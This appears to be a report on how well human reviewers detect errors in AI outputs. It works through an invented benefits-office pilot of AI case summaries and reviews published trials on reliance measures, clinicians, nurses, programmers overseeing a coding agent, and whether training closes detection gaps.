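*c* = ln[(share right × cost of a false rejection) ÷ (share wrong × cost of a missed error)] ÷ *d′*

If 80% of summaries are right and a missed error is as bad as a needless rejection, this gives ln(4) ÷ 1.90, or about 0.73. The caseworkers set their threshold almost exactly there, so they behaved as if the two mistakes were equally bad. If the office considers a missed error four times as bad as a needless rejection, the best threshold in the pilot is 0. Telling caseworkers how serious a missed error is may therefore help more than telling them to concentrate.

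These figures describe the group as a whole and may not reflect differences between caseworkers. Half could catch 90% of errors and the other half 30%. With only four planted errors per caseworker, individual values of *d′* mean little, and *d′* has no finite value for a caseworker who catches all four. A single pair of rates also can't show whether the two bell curves have the same width. If caseworkers rated their suspicion on a scale instead of only accepting or rejecting, the office could compare several thresholds and check the equal-width assumption.

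Researchers can also treat the case itself as the signal and calculate sensitivity separately for right and wrong AI outputs. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* did this with face matching, in which people judge whether two photographs show the same person. Participants performed much worse when the AI's prediction was wrong. They were less able to tell matching faces from non-matching ones, and in most of the experiments their threshold for giving one of the two answers also shifted. A wrong output can therefore impair both people's judgement of the case and their readiness to object.

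### Measures that need the user's first answer

When a caseworker accepts a correct summary, the four-cell table can't show whether it changed their mind or only confirmed what they already thought. It also can't show whether a caseworker who accepts a wrong summary would have made the same mistake alone. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) regard persuading a competent person to make a mistake as ethically different from failing to help someone who would have been wrong anyway.

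They therefore ask for an answer before showing the AI's advice and for a final answer afterwards. They leave out cases in which the first answer and the advice agree, because nobody can tell whom the person relied on. This leaves four outcomes:

| First answer | AI advice | Final answer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Correct reliance on the AI |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance |
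| Right | Wrong | Right | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance |

Relative AI reliance is how often people switch to the right answer when their first answer was wrong and the AI's advice was right. Relative self-reliance is how often people keep their first answer when it was right and the AI's advice was wrong. Ideally, both rates would be 100%.

Schemmer and colleagues tested the measures with 200 online participants, who judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The AI was normally right 86% of the time, but the researchers selected the reviews so that half of its advice was wrong. Without explanations, participants kept a right answer against wrong advice in 71.9% of cases and switched from a wrong answer to right advice in 29.6%. A second group saw the words that had influenced the AI's prediction highlighted. They switched to right advice more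 often, in 38.9% of cases, though the difference was borderline significant (*p* = 0.05). They kept right answers in 69.5% of cases, which was not significantly different from the first group.

The 71.9% may overstate how well participants detected errors, because people are only slightly better than chance at recognising fake hotel reviews. Participants got about 55% right on their own, so many of their right first answers must have been lucky guesses. Someone who sticks with a lucky guess hasn't necessarily noticed that the advice was wrong. The measure is more informative when people can do the task well by themselves, as most caseworkers can when they read a payslip.

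Other measures compare people's first answers with their final ones. Ibrahim and colleagues describe the switch fraction, which is how often people change their answer to match the AI's, and the weight of advice, which is used for numerical answers. The weight of advice is the change in the person's answer divided by the distance between their first answer and the advice. If a caseworker first puts the claimant's income at 1,800 a month, the AI summary gives 1,400 and the caseworker settles on 1,500, the weight is 300/400, or 0.75. That weight is too high if the true figure is 1,800 and too low if it is 1,400, so evaluators still need to calculate both measures separately for correct and incorrect advice.

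The names can confuse an organisation that compares its results with published ones. Raees and Papangelis show that researchers label the same sequence of answers and advice differently. Someone who starts with a wrong answer, receives correct advice and ends with the correct answer shows "correct AI reliance" in one scheme and "beneficial over-reliance" in another. Research on whether these schemes are valid across fields is limited, so a pilot report should give the count for each sequence along with its name.

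Asking for a first answer also changes the task. Schemmer and colleagues suggest their participants may have anchored on their first answers, which could explain why so few switched to correct advice. They describe their measure as an approximation of real behaviour. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, participants in one condition looked at the faces first and could then request the AI's advice. Those who requested it followed it more often than people who saw it from the start, whether it was right or wrong. Participants who went without advice made fewer errors when the AI was wrong and more when it was right. Overall performance didn't improve significantly.

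Caseworkers at the benefits office see the summary first in daily work, so the main pilot doesn't ask them for an answer before showing it. Schemmer and colleagues suggest estimating those first answers from cases that other people have solved without AI. The office can use the files that four colleagues processed without summaries. If three of the four found the second job in a file and most caseworkers with the wrong summary missed it, the summary probably misled them. But four people are too few for a precise estimate, and their answers can't show what any particular caseworker would have done without the summary.

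### Relying too much, or in the wrong cases

All the measures so far are based on how a decision turned out. But a caseworker who accepts a summary from a usually reliable tool, with no sign of an error, may have decided reasonably even if the summary later proves false. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) offers a measure that accounts for what the person could have known.

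One way to measure reliance is to consider only cases in which the person's own answer differs from the AI's. The reliance level is the share of these cases in which the person chooses the AI's answer. Researchers then compare it with the level of an ideal decision-maker who has the same information and uses it as well as possible. Someone who chooses the AI's answer more often than this ideal decision-maker over-relies on the AI.

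Suppose the office runs an extra session in which caseworkers write down their own reading first, and 100 of these readings differ from the summary. In each case, either the caseworker or the summary is right:

| Disagreement about | Cases | Summary right | Caseworker right | Caseworkers follow the summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 50 | 45 | 5 | 40 |
| Household members | 50 | 15 | 35 | 30 |

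Always following the summary would give 60 correct results, and always following the caseworker would give 40. The best rule is to follow the summary on income and the caseworker on household members, which would give 80. Combining the two sources can therefore add at most 20 correct results to the summary's 60.

The caseworkers follow the summary in 70 cases, although the best rule requires it in only 50. If they can't tell which cases within each row are the exceptions, they get about 60 right, no better than if they accepted every summary. An ideal decision-maker who had to follow the summary 70 times would follow it in all 50 income cases and 20 of the household cases, and would get 72 right. So the caseworkers get 20 fewer cases right than the best rule would, 8 because they follow the summary too often and 12 because they follow it in the wrong cases.

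Guo and colleagues express these two losses as fractions of the possible gain. Let *R* be the score of the best rule (80), *R*₀ the score of the better source alone (60), *R*ₘ the ideal score at the caseworkers' reliance level (72) and *B* their actual score (60):

reliance loss = (*R* − *R*ₘ) ÷ (*R* − *R*₀) = 8/20 = 0.4

discrimination loss = (*R*ₘ − *B*) ÷ (*R* − *R*₀) = 12/20 = 0.6

A general warning to trust the summaries less might reduce the reliance loss, but the caseworkers still wouldn't know where to be careful. They would know if they were told that the tool often gets household members wrong.

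This distinction changed the interpretation of an earlier experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered law school admission questions with AI help. Explanations improved their performance when the AI was right and worsened it when the AI was wrong, which suggested over-reliance. When Guo and colleagues reanalysed the data, they found that people followed the AI more often than they should have, but this reduced their performance very little. Most of the loss in performance came from accepting the AI's advice on the wrong questions.

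Their reanalysis of another experiment, in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews, showed that the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal combination of the two would hardly have beaten the AI alone. Such an experiment can't reveal much about whether people add anything. An organisation can check for this problem before its pilot by comparing the tool's mistakes with those its staff make unaided.

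Guo and colleagues also examined a study in which people predicted whether defendants would be arrested again. Participants who made their own prediction before seeing the AI's came closer to the ideal level of reliance, but were slightly worse at telling when the AI's prediction was better than their own.

The measure treats every decision as a choice between two answers, but a caseworker can settle on a third. The ideal score is also hard to estimate when every case is different. Guo and colleagues get a high estimate by assuming the ideal decision-maker could predict the outcomes in the data, and a low one by grouping similar cases. With 20 files, the office could form only a few rough groups like those in the example, and it would also need first answers. For most small pilots, the detection and false rejection rates for each type of error are a more realistic starting point.

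### Trust, confidence, time and override counts

Planting errors takes work, so organisations are often tempted to substitute measures that are easier to collect, most commonly questionnaires. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compared participants' scores on a questionnaire about trust and willingness to rely on an AI with how often they followed its advice. The correlation was moderate (*r* = 0.425), so the scores accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour.

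A trust score can't show whether people follow the right advice, even if it perfectly predicts how often they follow advice. In the experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, participants with more trust were more likely to switch to right advice and less likely to keep a right answer against wrong advice, but both effects were tiny, with standardised coefficients of 0.06 and −0.05. According to *Cognitive Performance Under AI Advice*, what matters is whether people's reliance changes with the quality of the recommendation.

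Users' opinions of a design can also be a poor guide to whether it reduces over-reliance. Ghosh and colleagues tested prompts meant to make people think before accepting an AI-generated plan. One asked about the assumptions behind a step, and another asked what would happen if a step changed or failed. Participants found the "what if" prompt more helpful, but in a direct comparison the group that saw it had the highest rate of over-reliance, and the group with the assumptions prompt had the lowest. A second analysis that adjusted for differences between participants and tasks found lower overall accuracy in the assumptions group, so the study doesn't settle which prompt is better.

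Confidence is a useful measure only when compared with accuracy. *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance* describes a study that recorded confidence before and after ChatGPT's advice and compared it with whether the answers were correct. The study also counted acceptance of wrong advice separately from overall agreement with the AI. A caseworker who becomes more confident after reading a wrong summary is at greater risk than one who accepts it with doubts, who may still check it. But Schemmer and colleagues' experiment found no detectable relationship between changes in confidence and whether people kept a right answer after receiving wrong advice.

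Review time is easy to log but hard to interpret. A caseworker who takes seven minutes may have read the file carefully or taken a phone call, and an experienced one may check the important facts in two minutes. Very short times are more informative, because nobody can compare a summary with the payslips in ten seconds. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest also tracking whether users open the sources. They note that little checking combined with high reliance may indicate over-reliance even when the usual measures look fine, as they will if the tool happened to be right. However, a caseworker may open a payslip and still not notice the second employer.

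The accuracy of final decisions matters to the office, but it doesn't measure oversight either. According to *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, research on AI-assisted decisions often wrongly treats reliance and decision quality as the same thing. Suppose a tool is right 80% of the time, and rejecting its output always turns a right result into a wrong one and a wrong result into a right one. Users who reject 30% of outputs at random get 62% of decisions right. If they cut their random rejections to 10%, they get 74% right, even though they are no better at recognising errors.

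After deployment, the office will usually see only the bottom row of the four-cell table, which gives the number of summaries accepted and rejected. If the override rate rises from 16% to 25%, the tool may have become worse or the caseworkers may have become more suspicious. To find out which, someone has to compare a sample of summaries with the full files. The sample must include accepted summaries, because the undetected errors are among them.

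### What reliance measures can miss

In *Over-Relying on Reliance*, Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025) object to judging clinical AI mainly by trust, reliance, acceptance and performance on the AI's own task ("TRAP"). They argue that these measures assume the clinician is answering the same question as the AI and accepts or rejects its answer, while clinicians' work is often broader.

People can use part of an output, or take an idea from it without following its recommendation. The AI's task may also be only a small part of the job. If an AI's wrong diagnosis leads a doctor to order another test, the patient may end up better off, but an experiment that ends with the diagnosis would record only that the AI misled the doctor. Similarly, a benefits summary with the wrong number of children might prompt a caseworker to phone the claimant, who then mentions an unrecorded change of address.

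The AI may also have a different role in the test than at work. In an experiment, clinicians may pay attention to a recommendation that would be useless in the hospital because it would appear after they had placed the order. Or they may find a use that the designers didn't intend, such as showing an explanation to a patient or using it to justify a decision to colleagues. Sivaraman and colleagues therefore doubt that results for an AI used as an assistant, for example, will hold for one used as an alarm.

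Sivaraman and colleagues recommend starting with the behaviour the tool is meant to improve and making the test as close as possible to the setting where that behaviour happens. Radiologists could write their diagnosis as free text, as they do for real patients, instead of clicking to accept or reject one. Researchers could simulate conversations with patients or within a care team to see whether the AI helps people communicate. Sivaraman and colleagues also recommend open-ended sessions in which clinicians try a working model. In one such study, they found that AI treatment recommendations didn't match what intensive care clinicians expected, and they turned to other roles for the AI.

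To measure partial use of generated text, Ibrahim and colleagues suggest comparing the user's draft with the final version, by counting edits or checking how similar the two are in meaning, and recording which parts of an output people accept. The benefits office can do this line by line. An edit count alone wouldn't be enough, because changing one digit in the rent may matter more than rewriting a paragraph.

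*Over-Relying on Reliance* is a position paper based on its authors' own work and earlier studies, so it doesn't test whether the broader measures better predict success after deployment. Sivaraman and colleagues don't want to abandon measures of trust and reliance. Their objection is strongest for tools that advise on one part of a complex decision. It is weaker against counting missed errors in a summary, where the facts have a known right answer and feed directly into a payment. The office can still follow their advice by extending each review to the end of the caseworker's job. The caseworker would calculate the payment and explain it to a colleague playing the claimant, and the office would record whether the amount is right, how long the whole claim took and whether the explanation matches the file.

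## How often do users catch the errors in controlled trials?

In the invented example, the caseworkers caught 60% of the planted errors. Participants in real trials have often done worse. When the AI was wrong, most groups got fewer than half of the cases right, though results varied widely: inexperienced radiologists got about 20% right, and radiology residents late in their training got about 90% right. Many of these trials used tools or outputs made for the experiment, so some resemble a pilot of a real product more closely than others. They also differ in how often the AI was wrong and in what the researchers compared, so an average of their percentages would mean little.

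### Nurses with accurate and misleading predictions

Joint Activity Testing measures how people perform with an AI tool when it works well, when it is mediocre and when it fails. Morey, Rayo and Woods, three systems engineers at Ohio State University, developed it in 2020 and describe it in *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025). Testers choose cases of increasing difficulty from the users' own field and include AI outputs that range from good to poor. People work through cases with and without the AI, and the testers compare the results for each level of AI performance instead of calculating one average.

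Most of the group's projects have had 20 to 30 participants, according to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025). This experiment had 462: 450 nursing students, mostly undergraduates, and 12 licensed nurses. Each reviewed ten past intensive care cases in a simulation of remote patient monitoring. For every case they saw the patient's vital signs, laboratory results and basic details, and they worked under one of four conditions:

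- no AI help
- an AI prediction, as a percentage, of how likely the patient was to need emergency care
- AI annotations that highlighted relevant data
- both the prediction and the annotations

The participants rated their concern for each patient from 0 to 10. Good performance meant giving high ratings to patients who were heading for an emergency and low ratings to the others. Participants performed 53% to 67% better with AI than without it when its predictions were most accurate, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading.

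These percentages compare the change in concern with how well participants told emergencies from non-emergencies without AI, and are not shares of patients. Suppose that, without AI, nurses' average concern is 7 for emergency patients and 3 for stable ones, a gap of 4 points. An improvement of 60% moves a rating 2.4 points in the right direction, so concern for an emergency patient rises from 7 to 9.4. A deterioration of 100% moves it 4 points in the wrong direction, from 7 to 3, the same as for a stable patient. At 120%, it falls to 2.2, below the rating for a stable patient.

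An average over all cases can hide this. Suppose that 90 of 100 predictions are accurate and improve performance by 60%, while the other 10 are badly misleading and worsen it by 110%. The average is a gain of 43%, and a hospital that saw only this figure would probably buy the tool. Yet in the ten misleading cases, nurses would rate emergency patients as stable or stable patients as emergencies. The average would be a loss only if more than 35% of the predictions were misleading.

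The algorithm got some cases wrong that nurses working without AI found easy, and its misleading predictions led nurses to misclassify these routine cases too. Follow-on analyses suggested that the nurses could not reliably tell when a prediction was wrong. Morey and colleagues conclude that the AI changed how the nurses thought about the patient, and that the nurses were not lazy or deliberately leaving the decision to the AI.

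Adding annotations to the prediction made no significant difference, even when the highlighted data did not support the prediction. Annotations alone had an effect similar to that of predictions, but weaker. Rayo thinks the prediction, shown as a solid red bar, overwhelmed everything else on the screen. An organisation can test this in a pilot by showing the same output in two formats.

The displays resembled products in use, but the researchers built them for the experiment. Most participants were students who took part through a course, and they rated their concern instead of deciding whether to call a doctor. Morey and colleagues say that testing people and AI together is currently the only reliable way to predict real-world effects, but this experiment didn't observe anyone in their daily work. It does give good evidence that the same tool can help in one case and do serious harm in another.

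### Experience and misleading radiology advice

In an earlier experiment, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with an AI suggestion. The first ten suggestions were right, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and 45.5% among very experienced ones.

The radiologists did the kind of task they do at work, so the experiment was fairly close to a simulation pilot. But 30% of the later suggestions were wrong, and a tool with that error rate would be unlikely to reach a hospital. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, treats simulated reading experiments as signals that need further testing. It concludes that the evidence of harm from relying on AI doesn't yet show how large or lasting the effect is.

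Atman and colleagues found an even larger difference between experience levels. Half of the risk estimates that their 20 residents saw were wrong. The table gives the share of cases in which the residents recommended the right next step, such as a biopsy:

| Residents | AI estimate right | AI estimate wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Early stage, all cases | 77.3% | 45.3% |
| Early stage, malignant cases | 92.0% | 48.0% |
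| Advanced, all cases | 90.7% | 89.3% |
| Advanced, malignant cases | 88.0% | 96.0% |

The advanced residents even did slightly better on malignant cases when the estimate was wrong, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

Atman's residents resisted wrong advice better than the very experienced radiologists in the earlier experiment, possibly because the residents read written descriptions of the findings, while the radiologists had to interpret the image themselves. A resident could compare the AI's percentage with a description of an obviously suspicious lump, for example. The wrong estimates were also easy to notice, since they differed from the right ones by 33 to 80 percentage points. Only ten of the residents were advanced, so their result doesn't establish that senior staff are safe from misleading advice.

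The residents also rated their confidence in each AI estimate from 1 to 5. The median fell from 5 for correct estimates to 1 for wrong ones among advanced residents, but only from 4 to 3 among early-stage residents. The early-stage residents seem to have had some doubts about the wrong estimates, but not enough to overrule them.

Neither result shows whether wrong advice is worse than no advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, describes a simulated diagnostic study that made this comparison with 223 healthcare professionals. Correct AI support made an accurate decision ten times as likely as it was without AI (presumably this refers to odds, since a probability above 10% can't increase tenfold). Incorrect support reduced accuracy significantly below the no-AI baseline, so some of these professionals would have decided correctly without the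 AI's advice.

### Doctors reviewing generated text

In the trial most like the benefits office's pilot, primary care doctors in a simulation reviewed AI-drafted replies to patients' messages, some of which contained planted errors. Biro and colleagues published it in 2025 as *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal Messages?*, the doctors missed two-thirds of the erroneous drafts on average. Between 13 and 15 participants did not sufficiently address the errors, according to a summary by epocrates, a medical reference service. Together these figures suggest that there were about 20 participants.

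Intended users read drafts, corrected them if necessary and sent them, as they would with the real tool. But no real patient was waiting for the answer. The two-thirds figure also covers only the erroneous drafts, so it doesn't measure how often users wrongly rejected correct ones.

The low detection rate in the simulation is compatible with the frequent editing seen in live pilots of the same kind of tool. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies from 2023 to 2025. In the live pilots, clinicians seldom used the drafts, and nearly all the drafts they did use needed editing before they sent them. Researchers commonly measured this editing by counting changed characters or words and comparing message lengths. The drafts were generally longer than clinicians' own replies, so much of the editing may have been shortening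 rather than correcting errors.

Qazi and colleagues tested diagnostic advice instead of drafted messages. Their randomised trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, ran in Pakistan from June to August 2025. According to its protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, 50 physicians enrolled. Before the test, they completed a course on how language models work, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the answers.

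Each physician then worked through six written cases in random order. The control group received advice without errors, while some of the other group's advice contained errors. According to the registration on MedPath, these errors were subtle and clinically significant, but trained doctors should have been able to identify them. The physicians could choose whether to consult the model. The reviewers who scored the answers didn't know which group each physician belonged to.

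Sánchez reports that wrong advice misled physicians despite their training. Because the trial compared wrong advice with right advice, it measures only how much worse physicians did when the advice was wrong. It resembles a pilot less than the message study does, because the physicians were solving written cases, not using a tool for their own patients. But it suggests that a course beforehand does not remove the need for a pilot.

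### Programmers overseeing a coding agent

An AI agent carries out a task in several steps and returns the finished work, so its user may not have followed how the agent produced it. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) studied whether people notice mistakes in such work. The 36 participants, who were aged 19 to 35 and knew at least basic Python, each used a coding agent for six short programming tasks.

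The agent's first version of the code was correct in two of the six tasks. In two more, the code had a defect that made an automatic test fail, and a comment explained the problem. In the remaining two, the code had a silent defect, meaning that it passed the test but violated one of the requirements. The researchers had told participants that passing the test did not guarantee the code was correct.

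Participants readily spotted the defects that made the test fail. They fixed only 28 of 71 silent ones, or 39%. Dissanayake and colleagues went through the recorded messages, test runs and edits to find out where the checking broke down:

| How far participants got | Tasks with a silent defect |
|---|---|
| Finished the task with a recorded result | 71 |
| Checked the code beyond the required test | 65 |
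| Checked for a problem specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed the other two defects without taking all of these steps. Very few people skipped checking altogether. The most common cause of failure was a check too general to find the problem, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to review its own code.

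In one task, the code had to add up a member's charges, subtract refunds and leave out cancelled amounts, but the agent's version ignored refunds. A participant could test a cancelled charge, see the right answer and still miss the defect. Testing a charge of 50 with a refund of 50 would have exposed it, because the code would have returned a balance of 50 instead of zero. In five of the 35 tasks with revealing evidence, the participant had a result on the screen that exposed the defect but did not recognise what it meant.

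Participants were usually confident when they missed a defect. In 34 of the 43 failures (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met all requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the defect. Typing speed, deletions and cursor movement didn't distinguish successful reviews from failed ones either. Participants who fixed the defect spent more of their time not typing (62% compared with 43%), perhaps because they were reading or thinking.

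They also took longer, an average of 10.8 minutes compared with 5.8. Repairing a defect takes time, so this difference doesn't show that an organisation could raise its detection rate just by making people spend longer. Self-rated thoroughness was more useful than confidence, but mainly for comparing the same person's work on different tasks. The sixteen participants who fixed one silent defect and missed the other rated their checking an average of 0.93 points higher, on a five-point scale, for the task with the defect they fixed.

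Programming skill made a large difference. Beginners fixed 16.7% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. An organisation that chooses its most enthusiastic AI users as reviewers may therefore not get its best reviewers.

The difficulty of the defects mattered at least as much. Participants fixed 75% of the defects in the charges task but only 8% in another, although the researchers had not noticed such a large difference in their preliminary tests. The overall fix rate of 39% therefore depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose.

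After the first three tasks, participants saw which of their solutions had been wrong. In the second half they fixed 51.4% of the silent defects, up from 27.8%, but practice may explain part of the improvement. Seeing the agent fail may also have made them more alert for a short time. When a silent defect came immediately after a visible failure, participants fixed 12 of 24. When one correct task came between the two, they fixed 1 of 11. The second figure comes from only six people, so Dissanayake and colleagues consider the pattern suggestive. If it is real, telling caseworkers immediately about each error they miss would temporarily raise their detection rate.

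The participants worked with an agent and could edit, test and question its code, so the task was more realistic than accepting or rejecting a label. But the programs were short, the researchers controlled the agent's mistakes, and nothing depended on the result. One participant said the tasks felt low-stakes and so didn't seem to deserve as much effort. Reviewers at work might check more carefully because the stakes are higher, but they would also have far more code to read.

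### Do people add anything to the AI?

A reviewer can correct the AI only if they know, or can find out, something it got wrong. Complementarity is the idea that a person and an AI together can do better than either alone because they make different mistakes. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea on questions that required specialist knowledge, fact-checking, reading long texts or detecting deception. More than 420 people recruited online answered the questions, as did the language model GPT-5-mini.

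The model answered 68.9% of the questions correctly, while the majority human answer was correct on 49.9%. The majority was right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of the questions. Since the model was wrong on about 31%, unaided people could have corrected fewer than a third of its mistakes, even if they had known when to overrule it. When the researchers used confidence scores to choose between the human and AI answers, accuracy rose to just 69.3%.

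They also gave people AI help with questions on which the model had low confidence. Participants saw the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. The model's own first choice was wrong on 62% of these questions. Human accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the 37.7% that the model achieved alone. That sounds like complementarity, but most of the gain came from accepting correct suggestions:

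| Questions | Change in human accuracy with AI help |
|---|---|
| Model right | +17.4 percentage points |
| Model wrong | +5.3 percentage points, not statistically significant |

Some participants used a wrong suggestion as a shortcut, especially when checking would have been tedious. They also tended to favour the first of the two answers, even when the second was correct. Wrong suggestions did not make the group perform worse overall, although they did make the nurses perform worse. Xu and colleagues note that their participants weren't experts, and that experts might produce very different results. The experiment is therefore a poor substitute for a pilot with caseworkers, who know the rules and have the file.

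Professional knowledge doesn't guarantee a gain from using AI either. Sánchez describes a randomised trial in which physicians diagnosed written cases with or without access to GPT-4. Those with access scored 76%, those without it 74%, and the model alone 92%. Since the model did much better than the physicians who could use it, many of them must have failed to get or accept good advice. But a later trial of GPT-4 in patient care tasks found a modest improvement, according to *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*.

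People might review more effectively if they learned where a tool tends to fail, but an experiment by Anthis and colleagues found little sign that seeing a tool fail at easy tasks makes people trust it less overall than seeing it fail at hard ones. Participants watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams, saw it fail on either the simplest or the most complex ones, and then bid for the chance to use it. A successful diagram earned them 50 cents. Those who had seen failures on easy diagrams bid an average of 23 cents, and those who had seen failures on hard ones bid 25 cents, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

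The number of failures only slightly affected the bids. Participants who saw one failure in ten bid 27 cents on average, and those who saw five bid 21. If the tool had kept failing at the same rates, the expected reward would have been 45 cents for the first group and 25 for the second. People may have bid low because they disliked the risk or doubted that they could write a good prompt. Participants were told which diagrams had failed, so the experiment measured their willingness to use the tool after known errors, not their ability to find errors.

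### When review removes most errors

The best-known evidence for human review comes from dictated medical notes. *For the record* reports that human review reduced the share of notes with a clinically significant error from 63.6% to 7.8%. If doctors achieved this reduction by checking drafts, the low detection rates in the other studies would seem to result from laboratory conditions.

The original study, *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018), examined 217 real notes by 144 physicians. Speech recognition software turned each dictation into text, a professional transcriptionist edited the text, and the physician reviewed and signed it. The researchers made their own careful transcript of each recording and compared it with the software's text, the edited text and the signed note. They counted an error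 as clinically significant if it could plausibly change how someone interpreted the note.

| Version of the note | Notes with a clinically significant error | Number of such errors |
|---|---|---|
| Software output | 138 (63.6%) | 468 |
| After the transcriptionist | 32 (14.7%) | 41 |
| After the physician signed | 17 (7.8%) | 21 |

The transcriptionists reduced the number of significant errors by 91%, and the physicians then reduced the remainder by 49%. The physicians' task was probably harder, because the transcriptionists had presumably already removed the most obvious errors. But some of the remaining problems were obvious too. Transcriptionists had marked passages they couldn't understand for the physician to fill in, and 16 signed notes still contained these marks. In three of those notes, the missing word was clinically significant.

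Review worked very well when professional transcriptionists did it, but only moderately well when physicians did it before signing the notes. Editing was the transcriptionists' whole job, and they could compare the text with the recording. They also had good reason to expect errors, because nearly every software transcript contained at least one. The physicians had many other things to do and received text that someone had already checked. Zhou and colleagues doubt that physicians have enough time to review their notes even superficially.

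This was not a controlled trial, and speech recognition software makes different errors from a language model that writes a summary. An invented sentence in a fluent summary may be harder to notice than "grown mass" instead of "groin mass", which sounds wrong to anyone who knows the patient. But the notes came from ordinary work and the software made the errors itself, so the study was less artificial than one with planted errors.

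Large trials of AI in medical imaging also show good results. Sánchez reports on a Swedish breast-screening trial that assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported reading or to the usual reading by two radiologists. With AI, radiologists detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 5.0, and their reading workload fell by 44%. Between screening rounds, 1.55 cancers per 1,000 women appeared with AI and 1.76 without it, and the researchers concluded that AI-supported reading was no worse. The rate with AI might have been higher if radiologists had relied too readily on its negative results.

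This result is compatible with that of the 27-radiologist experiment. The screening trial measured how well radiologists and the AI performed together at the AI's natural error rate, whereas in the experiment, 30% of the later suggestions were deliberately wrong. If an AI is usually right, its benefits in the many ordinary cases can exceed the harm in the few where it misleads someone. The trial shows that radiologists and AI worked well together, but not how often the radiologists corrected the AI.

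In colonoscopy, AI marks possible growths during the examination. In a trial with 685 patients, doctors using AI found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 54.8% of patients, compared with 40.4% without AI. The doctor can inspect the marked spot immediately, so a false alarm is relatively easy to check. The review of medical education reports more generally that people are more likely to defer to AI outputs that are harder to verify.

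Users can miss errors even when they have easy access to evidence. The programmers could test their code whenever they wanted, but many didn't know what to test. The junior residents had the same case descriptions as their senior colleagues and still followed the wrong estimates. Review seems to work best when reviewers have the skill to do the task themselves, a source they can compare with the output, a specific idea of what could be wrong, and enough time to look. These studies didn't vary all four independently, so they don't show how much each contributes.

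The benefits office's caseworkers have some of these advantages. They know how to process a claim, and the file is on the screen beside the summary. But like the physicians, they have only a few minutes to make a decision. They may also check only what the summary mentions and miss what it omits. The office can test for this by giving half of the caseworkers a short list of questions for each file, such as "Do the payslips come from more than one employer?", and comparing how many omissions the two groups catch.

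## What do pilots reveal about gaps in training, and does training close them?

Training helps staff who miss errors only if they lack the knowledge or skill to catch them. In the benefits office's pilot, caseworkers accepted 32 of the 80 wrong summaries. The office needs to know why before it decides what to change.

### Finding out why someone missed an error

Gaube and colleagues set out what overseers need in order to notice a problem and act on it. The relevant information must be available, and the overseer must detect it and interpret it correctly. The overseer must then be able to intervene, which takes permission, skill and willingness, and the intervention must be feasible in the time available. For a small pilot, these conditions come down to four questions:

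| Question | Typical causes of failure | Likely remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Was the information available? | A document is missing, late or in another system | Give users access to it |
| Did the user notice it? | A confusing screen, too little time, not knowing where to look | Change the screen, allow more time or train people where to look |
| Did the user interpret it correctly? | A wrong idea of how the tool works or what the rules require | Training, clear standards, feedback on past decisions |
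| Could the user act on it? | No permission, a slow procedure, fear of the consequences | Change the authority, the procedure or the targets |

The office investigates these questions in the debriefing by showing each caseworker the page that contradicts the summary. If the page surprises them, they probably never noticed it. If they remember the page but thought it agreed with the summary, they misinterpreted it. If they knew about the error, they were unable or unwilling to correct it. People don't always remember their reasons accurately, so the office also checks the log of which documents each caseworker opened.

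One of the missed errors was in a summary that listed a single employer, although the file contained payslips from two. The caseworker opened the document labelled "Payslips" and saw nothing wrong, because the second employer's payslips were in an unlabelled scan that she never opened. Most of the colleagues who had processed the file without a summary found the second job, because they read the whole file. A course could tell caseworkers to open every scan, but they have only eight minutes, so labelling the scans would be more reliable.

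In another summary, the tool wrote that the claimant's partner worked part-time. The caseworker noticed that the file didn't mention this, but assumed the tool had taken it from tax records. In fact, the tool reads only the case file. The gap in his training was narrow. He needed to know which documents the tool uses and that it sometimes invents facts. A general lesson on language models would cover only the second point.

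In the third case, the summary gave the rent as 640 a month instead of 460. The caseworker saw from the tenancy agreement that this was wrong. But changing a figure required a supervisor's approval and her eight minutes were almost over, so she accepted the summary. Training would not have helped her, since she had already spotted the error. Gaube and colleagues warn that an organisation can create an illusion of control by making people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it. They also mention productivity targets that reward staff for accepting outputs quickly.

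Sorting all the misses this way shows how much a course could improve detection. Suppose the office traces 14 of the 32 misses to documents that caseworkers didn't notice, 9 to misunderstandings and 9 to errors that they noticed but didn't correct. A course that cleared up every misunderstanding and did nothing else would raise the detection rate from 60% to 71% (57 of 80), leaving 23 errors still missed.

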